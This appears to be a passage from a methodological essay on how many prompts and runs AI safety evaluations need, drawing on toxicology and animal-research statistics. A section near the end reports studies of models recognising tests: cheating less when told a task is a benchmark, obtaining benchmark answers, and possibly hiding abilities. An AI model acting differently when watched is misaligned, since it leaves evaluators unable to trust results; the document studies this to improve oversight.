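A claim that one model's harm rate is below a limit involves no second model, so there is nothing to pair. Pairing can help in a comparison, but only if both models fail on some of the same items. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model. The usual formula for two independent samples gives the same result:

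> n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

The value 1.645 is for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect only an improvement. The two-sided test used earlier requires about 4,670 items. If failures are spread randomly across the items, the two models will almost never fail on the same one, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed. In the best case, the new model fails only on items that the old model also failed. The comparison then requires about 1,230 items, which is still more than many safety benchmarks contain.

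Repeating the same requests has a similar limit. Suppose a model always answers 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. An evaluator who runs 30 requests ten times each has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful answers in the 300 runs. That result shows only that the model answers fewer than about 10% of harmful requests, which running each request once would also have shown.

Repeating a request helps to find harmful answers that a model rarely gives to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token. After 10,000 runs per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With so many runs, however, this share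 would be inflated even if the judge mistook only a very small fraction of harmless answers for harmful ones.

One confirmed harmful run is still enough to support the claim that a model can do something. Kaur calculates that if a test wrongly reports a capability 5% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by up to 20, while a clean result barely changes them.

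### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which also underlies Wald's test, to measure how much evidence a completed benchmark provides. Suppose the model's harm rate is either p or half of p. The probability of a clean result at rate p, divided by its probability at half that rate, is

> [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the ratio is 0.073 when p is 1%. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. The effect shrinks quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

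| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 times, towards the lower rate | 6.8 times, towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times, towards the lower rate | 1.5 times, towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times, towards the lower rate | 1.9 times, towards the higher rate |

In the top row, a result with one harmful answer still favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average. In the bottom row, finding no harmful answers barely helps distinguish the two rates, since either model would probably give none.

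The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks both rates equally likely before the test. Under Kaur's rule, the regulator should release the model only once the odds reach 100 to 1. If no answers are harmful, reaching those odds takes 915 prompts when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

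Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean answers cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate (half of p). Below this boundary, no feasible passive benchmark (a fixed set of prompts written in advance) is enough to certify a model as safe, and the developer needs other evidence. The exact boundary depends on Kaur's choices. Allowing ten times as many prompts would lower it tenfold, and comparing p with zero instead of half of p would halve it. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm lies below the boundary.

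### Eight benchmarks and the rates they can test

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight published safety benchmarks, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. None has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. That chance is 15% for the smallest benchmark, 19% for HarmBench, 23% for AdvBench and 59% for the largest. When the starting rate is 8%, four of the eight have enough items to detect a halving with 80% power.

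The eight benchmarks are better at ruling out a high harm rate in a single model. Seven of them have the 299 items needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model that gives harmful answers to one request in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur calculated the audit's results from assumed harm rates and the number of items in each benchmark, without running any models. Two of the eight benchmarks do not measure harmful answers directly. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculation also treats all items as independent, so related prompts would make the real shortfall larger.

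Even with enough items, the result may not apply to real use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 requests from ordinary users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests. This difference may not matter for a claim about attackers, whose requests are also unusual, but there was no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

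### High doses in small groups

Toxicologists cannot simply use more animals either. A standard rodent cancer test uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose and lasts two years. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. A regulator may be concerned about one extra cancer in 100,000 people. Ruling out a risk that small would take about 300,000 tumour-free animals, even if untreated animals never developed tumours.

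Toxicologists usually test for rare harms by giving animals far more of a chemical than people encounter. The highest dose is roughly the most that the animals can take without serious poisoning. If the chemical causes cancer, tumours should then be common enough to appear in a small group. The toxicologists then have to extrapolate from these results to estimate the risk at ordinary doses.

Suppose 10% of animals develop tumours because of a dose 1,000 times the human one. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the human risk is one in 10,000. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, the human risk is one in 10 million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, there may be no human risk. We cannot tell which of these is true by testing a small group at a high dose.

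Supporters of the proportional rule argue that a single damaged stretch of DNA can start a tumour, so no dose of a DNA-damaging chemical is completely safe. They add that people are exposed to other causes of cancer, and a small extra dose may add to a process already under way. Critics, including the biochemist Bruce Ames, reply that nearly poisonous doses kill cells, and that the rapid cell division that replaces them can itself promote tumours. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats given very high doses, but apparently through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

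Larger experiments have not settled how to extrapolate to low doses in general. In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to study doses that cause tumours in around 1% of mice. Liver tumours increased almost in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare at low doses and then rose steeply, so the right extrapolation depended on the organ even for one chemical in one kind of mouse.

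### Stronger elicitation

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a behaviour. Stronger elicitation serves the same purpose as a high dose in an animal study. If this raises the old model's harm rate from 1% to 10%, and the new model's rate is still half the old model's, the comparison needs about 340 prompts per model instead of 3,679.

The extrapolation is as uncertain as in toxicology. A model that fails half as often as another under pressure may not fail half as often in ordinary use, and their ranking can even reverse. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 runs per request it had given harmful answers to more of them.

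For claims about misuse, however, the evaluator may not need to extrapolate, because an attacker can choose the strongest elicitation available. This differs from chemical testing, since people do not choose to consume 1,000 times the usual amount of a chemical. A test using the strongest elicitation measures the relevant condition directly, provided the evaluator's methods are as good as the attacker's.

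Kaur shows that a test is informative only if safe and unsafe models respond to it differently, even if it often succeeds in eliciting harm. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.10). Failures in five independent campaigns of this kind would provide less evidence than one failure in the more selective campaign.

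These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Toxicologists include a known carcinogen in some tests for the same reason, to show that the test can detect one. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities would also be detected less often than the reference model, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

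### Guided and random search

An evaluator looking for a rare failure can also choose where to look. Russell and Burch argued that guided research wastes far fewer animals than trial and error, and took an example from Charles Hume, the founder of UFAW. One laboratory tested 3,500 organic compounds, chosen as randomly as it could, for activity against tuberculosis. It found eleven that worked, but other researchers had already discovered ten of them by following leads of some kind.

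Russell and Burch admitted that the case against random search can be overstated, since it is hard to know whether guided research would have been faster for the same effort. They also said that trial and error might be reasonable for finding out what effects a new substance has, which they distinguished from looking for a substance with a particular effect.

To find out whether a model can help with a specific dangerous task, an evaluator with a good idea of where it might fail should start there, since one confirmed failure would answer the question without thousands of random runs. Some random testing is still worth doing to estimate the harm rate and to find harms nobody has thought of.

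### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A request that produces harm in one run out of 100 gets the same yes-or-no score as one that never does if the model refuses both when tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each request's probability of producing harm. They then use the ten highest probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

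The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces harm with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many requests have reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has an exponent of 2.67 and the riskiest of 100,000 has 1.78. The forecast for 100,000 requests is therefore a request that produces harm in about 1.7% of runs. In mathematical terms, the method converts each probability to a score,

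> score = −ln(−ln p)

and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests above it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, predicts such a line for many distributions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were this close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed that the scores of all the requests were normally distributed, were too low 72% of the time.

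This saves requests but not necessarily runs. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model, which takes a single calculation but misses other harmful answers with the same meaning. In a more realistic check, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, at least a million runs in all. A hundred runs per request are too few to measure a probability of one in a million, so the evaluator needs either access to the model's probabilities or very many runs.

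The method also assumes that evaluation requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would cover six.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found that the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used toxic prompts from real users and counted a response as harmful if it began with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

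They explain how this can happen even when the evaluation is a fair sample. If one request in 5,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation with 500 requests will probably contain none of them, while a deployment with 50,000 will contain about ten. The line is then based only on the safer kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. Their method reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three, but it changes the model and requires a large set of requests for training. For an existing model, a low forecast is weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator has good reason to think no dangerous kind of request is missing from the evaluation.

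### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one run out of 10,000, while an altered version gives the same answer in half of its runs. Each harmful answer from the altered version gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of 100 runs are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is

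> 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001

The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly a million runs to be as precise.

Real savings are much smaller, because a model can give many different harmful answers and the altered version does not make them all equally common. If the altered version never produces the kind that accounts for nine-tenths of the real risk, the estimate will usually be ten times too low, and the results will not show the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). If the altered version produces the missing kind only occasionally, the first such answer gets a very large weight and sharply raises the estimate.

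*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is early work on this problem from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token a very small model's first choice. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 model calls, importance sampling gave better estimates than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

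That comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real test. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated it without the adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too high may be better than one that is wrongly zero.

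Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs per request with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 runs. But a harmful answer that rare appears only about once on average in 10,000 ordinary runs, and the comparison left out requests for which those runs produced no harmful answers. The comparison was therefore least reliable for the rarest harms, for which reducing the number of runs would help most.

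The researchers also had 25 harmless-looking rewordings written for nearly every request. Some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording can be far off for another. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and a judge that can recognise harm.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. After that preparation, each estimate took only 128 runs. The estimates were still rough. For the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the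 true probability, on average. That may be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to compare two similar models.

An evaluator without access to the model's weights can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces an answer above a first level of severity, one in ten of those answers is above a second level, and one in ten of those is above a third, the probability of an answer above the third level is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The approach works only if the evaluator can grade how close an answer is to the harm. Length is easy to grade, but a refusal may give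 no sign of how close the model came to helping.

The 200 evaluations also depend on an artificial distribution of prompts, which the researchers generated with another language model's vocabulary. Changing that model substantially changed the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their results for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users would see the behaviour.

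## Checking a smaller evaluation before relying on it

A reviewer of a shortened evaluation must check whether it has enough runs to support its claim and whether it contains errors that more runs would not remove. Checking the number of runs is mostly arithmetic, provided the evaluator supplies enough detail. Finding the other errors requires examining the judge, the items and the model's behaviour under test.

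### Auditing a claimed saving

Suppose a company wants to compare a new model with an old one. Its usual plan is to run each model ten times on each of 200 items, for 4,000 runs in all. It now proposes to run each model once on each of 616 items, for 1,232 runs, and says the two plans can detect the same difference.

The reviewer can check this with the paired sample-size formula, solved for the difference. With Miller's illustrative figures, the paired item variance is 1/9 and each model's run variance is 1/6. At a 5% significance level and 80% power,

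> 200 items, ten runs each: 2.8 × √((1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60) / 200) ≈ 7.5 points
>
> 616 items, one run each: 2.8 × √((1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 616) ≈ 7.5 points

If the items are independent, the company is right and saves 69% of the runs. But it needs 416 more items, so it saves money only if each one costs less than about 6.7 runs.

Now suppose the company made the 616 items by filling in about 62 templates ten times each, and reports a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The detectable difference grows by the square root of the design effect, from 7.5 points to about 14.5. Detecting a 7.5-point difference would then take about 4,560 runs, so the saving would be lost.

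However, that calculation assumes that 0.3 is the correlation between score differences from single runs, which is impossible with these variances. Three-quarters of the variance of a single-run difference comes from chance in the runs, which items from one template do not share, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.25. If 0.3 is instead the correlation between the items' true differences, the design effect applies only to the item variance:

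> 2.8 × √((3.7 × 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 616) ≈ 9.7 points

In the worst case, all ten versions of a template behave identically, and the evaluation is equivalent to running 62 items ten times each.

| Items from one template | Detectable difference (points) | Runs needed to detect 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.5 | 1,232 |
| True differences correlated at 0.3 | 9.7 | about 2,060 |
| Identical | 13.6 | 4,000 |

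With a correlation of 0.3, the proposed evaluation has only a 58% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points. If the company also analyses the items as independent, it will report a difference between two equally safe models 13% of the time instead of 5%. If the versions are identical, the chance of detection falls to 34% and that false-positive rate rises to 28%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many templates there are and which scores the company correlated.

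### Harms the judge reports by mistake

More runs narrow the interval around the rate that the judge reports, which may not be the true harm rate. Two properties of the judge determine the difference. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags:

> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

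Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 answers, the judge flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

These false flags also make improvements harder to detect. If a new model halves the true rate to 0.05%, the observed rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%. Detecting the halving with 80% power in unrelated samples would take about 47,000 answers per model with a perfect judge and about 840,000 with this judge.

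An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

> true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges. Here it gives (1.09% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But if the evaluator had estimated the false-positive rate as 0.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate, and an estimate of 1.2% would give a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative, and one of the judge's error rates for one dataset was estimated from only three labelled examples.

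The correction also can't recover harms when the judge reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an evaluator who reuses error rates measured on an earlier model assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on the new one. If the new model words harmful answers more carefully, the judge may miss more of them.

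For rare harms, it is usually better to have people read every flagged answer. In the example above, they would read about 109 answers and confirm nine. This removes the false positives without the need to estimate how common they are, but it doesn't find the harms that the judge missed.

Estimating how many harmful answers the judge missed requires many answers known to be harmful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a calibration sample of 100 items, only two of them defective. Missing one of the two lowers the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests labelling 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, then weighting the results by how common each kind is. For a safety test, the evaluator may have to take harmful answers from a less safe model, and should check that they resemble those the new model would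 give.

### Certifying a limit with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit when a judge scores most of the answers. The evaluator has people label a small random sample, uses it to estimate the judge's error rates, and makes the passing threshold stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

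Take the earlier limit of 25%. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 20 harmful, and the judge flags 90% of these and 10% of the other 80. A model exactly at the limit would then have an observed rate of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. If the judge also scores 10,000 new answers, the threshold is

> 0.30 − 1.645 × √(0.000021 + 0.000281 + 0.000633) ≈ 0.25

The three terms under the root are the variances due to the 10,000 answers, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-positive rate. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of the answers, which corresponds to a true rate of 18.7%. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would pass at a measured rate below 17.9%, so the 10,000 judged answers add little. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model could pass at up to 24.1%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled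 sample, so a reviewer should check its size before the number of runs.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two collections of offensive comments and one of harmful answers, using small models. The risk of passing an unsafe model stayed at about 5%. Compared with using human labels alone, adding a good judge made it much easier to recognise a safe model, but adding a poor one could make it harder. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better, although it is less useful for finding out what is wrong with the judge. The 5% guarantee is approximate for small samples, and the researchers warn that it may be less accurate for rare failures.

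The method can be demanding when the limit on harmful answers is low. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the judge again has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the latter estimated from 1,000 harmless answers. Even with unlimited judged answers, a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 0.57% of them. A model that never gives a harmful answer would fail, because the judge would wrongly flag 1% of its answers. Evaluators would need about 34,000 labelled harmless answers to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough for such a model to pass even half the time.

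### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. These figures don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

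The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

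In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since an obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and prompt a refusal. The researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but still did what the operator had asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it had little effect.

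Developers' own reports leave the size of the problem uncertain. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 links the model's internal awareness of a test to one of its choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

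Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers. In a test of harmful behaviour, a model could also act worse than usual because it believes its actions have no consequences.

A reviewer can ask for a paired comparison on the same items, with and without a statement that the items are a test. Detecting a fall from 34% to 7% takes about 31 independent runs per condition, while detecting a fall from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400. A difference shows that awareness of the test affects behaviour. The absence of a difference is harder to interpret, because the model may not respond to the statement or may have identified the test without it. Items copied from real use, with private details removed, are a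 useful third condition.

### Test items unlike real use

Kaur sets three conditions for a safety claim: enough data, test inputs that resemble real use, and results that generalise beyond the items tested. Reducing the number of runs directly affects the amount of data, and it can also make the test inputs less like real use if the evaluator drops the most expensive items.

For example, suppose 80% of a model's real tasks are short conversations with a harm rate of 1%, and 20% are long agent tasks with a harm rate of 10%. The overall rate is 2.8%. An evaluator who drops the long tasks to save money will measure 1%, however many conversations they add. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found such a gap between chat and agent tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an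 agent.

### What animal researchers learned from cutting too far

Many animal studies have been too small. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the median power of neuroscience studies was about 21%. They also looked at two groups of studies on how rodents learn mazes. The first group had 18% power and used 22 animals on average, but would have needed 134 for 80% power. The second had 31% power and used 24 animals on average, but would have needed 68.

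Low power also makes positive results less reliable. Suppose 20 of 100 tested effects are real. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, researchers will find 16 of the real effects and four false ones, so 80% of the positive results are correct. With 20% power, they will find four real effects and four false ones, so only half are correct.

Significant effects also tend to be exaggerated in small studies, because an effect reaches significance there mainly when chance has made it look large. In the audit example with identical versions of each template, a true difference of 7.5 points would reach significance about a third of the time, and the significant estimates would average nearly 13 points.

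Many animal studies also lacked basic protections against bias. Randomisation prevents researchers from giving a treatment to the healthier animals, and blinding prevents them from scoring an animal differently because they know which treatment it received. Kilkenny and colleagues surveyed 271 papers in 2009 and found that 87% did not report randomisation and 86% did not report blinding. Bebarta and colleagues found in 2003 that animal studies in emergency medicine that used neither method had about five times the odds of a positive result. Part of that gap could come from other weaknesses in the same studies.

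Evaluators need both protections too. They should choose the items for a shortened test at random within planned groups, and alternate or randomise the order in which the models run. They should hide which model and condition produced each answer from both the judge and the people who check the judge, and hide the judge's verdict from those people as well. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the human labels towards it.

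The ARRIVE guidelines of 2010 listed 20 things that papers on animal experiments should report, including how researchers chose the sample size and whether they used randomisation and blinding. Many journals endorsed them, but practice changed little. Hair and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger measure at *PLOS ONE*, which requested a completed ARRIVE checklist for a random half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts. None of the published papers in either half complied fully. The checklist clearly improved only the reporting of how the animals were housed and cared for. The 2020 revision of the guidelines put ten essential items first.

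A checklist that nobody verifies is therefore unlikely to make shortened AI evaluations reliable. Requiring researchers to share their data may work better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments with human participants, cites evidence that journals that require this publish more reproducible results. It also reports that about a quarter of articles in fields with data and code requirements contain non-trivial coding errors, which others can find only if they have the files.

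### What to ask for

The reviewer should first ask for a dated plan written before the results were known. The plan should state the claim, the experimental unit, the smallest difference that matters, and how the evaluator will choose the items and analyse the scores. It should also fix the model version, harness and judge. The reviewer can then compare the plan with the final report and ask about every change.

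Some changes are acceptable. Kaplan studied two kinds of behaviour because they had shown the clearest shifts in a preliminary run. Reusing the same questions would have favoured a positive result, so he wrote new questions and reported only their results.

Evaluators must also compare the shortened evaluation with the full one, as Pilditch did when testing optstop. Those who use a shortened test regularly can run the full one on a random sample of model versions, and on any version whose result is close to a limit. They should decide beforehand how much disagreement between the two tests is acceptable.

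A few agreements between the shortened and full tests are weak evidence that the shortened test is reliable. If the two tests lead to the same decision for ten randomly chosen model versions, they could still disagree on as many as 26% of all versions, and the next generation of models may behave differently from all ten. When the full test is too expensive to repeat, the evaluator can at least run a random sample of the items that the shortened test omits. If 100 such items produce no harm, the harm rate among the omitted items is probably below 3%. Agreement with the full test also does not reveal errors that both tests share, such as those caused by a poor judge or a model that recognises that it is being tested.

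The reviewer also needs the result of every run, with a code for the item, its source, the model version, the test conditions and the judge's score. These records make it possible to recalculate the paired and clustered standard errors. An evaluator can publish them without revealing dangerous requests or letting future models train on the test. If item-level results are unavailable, the reviewer can still calculate a paired standard error from each model's standard error (SE) and the correlation between their item scores, using a formula that Miller gives:

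> paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If both standard errors are 2 points and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2 points with pairing and 2.8 points without it. Miller recommends publishing the correlation for every comparison.

Finally, the plan should say when the evaluator will add runs. The safest reason to add them is a larger variance than expected, because this does not depend on which model is ahead. In the audit example, the plan assumed that the score differences would have a variance of 4/9, or about 0.44. If the first 616 independent items give a variance of 0.60, the evaluator needs 616 × 0.60/(4/9), or about 830 items, to detect a difference of 7.5 points. Adding about 215 items for this reason barely affects the false-positive rate, but adding them because the result narrowly missed significance would increase it, as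 would any other unplanned look at the results.

Other triggers should lead to a different response, because adding runs would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. If the short and full tests disagree by more than the plan allows, the evaluator should return to the full test. If human reviewers overturn many of the judge's verdicts, the evaluator should rescore the answers with a better judge. If telling the model about the test changes its behaviour, the evaluator needs more realistic items.
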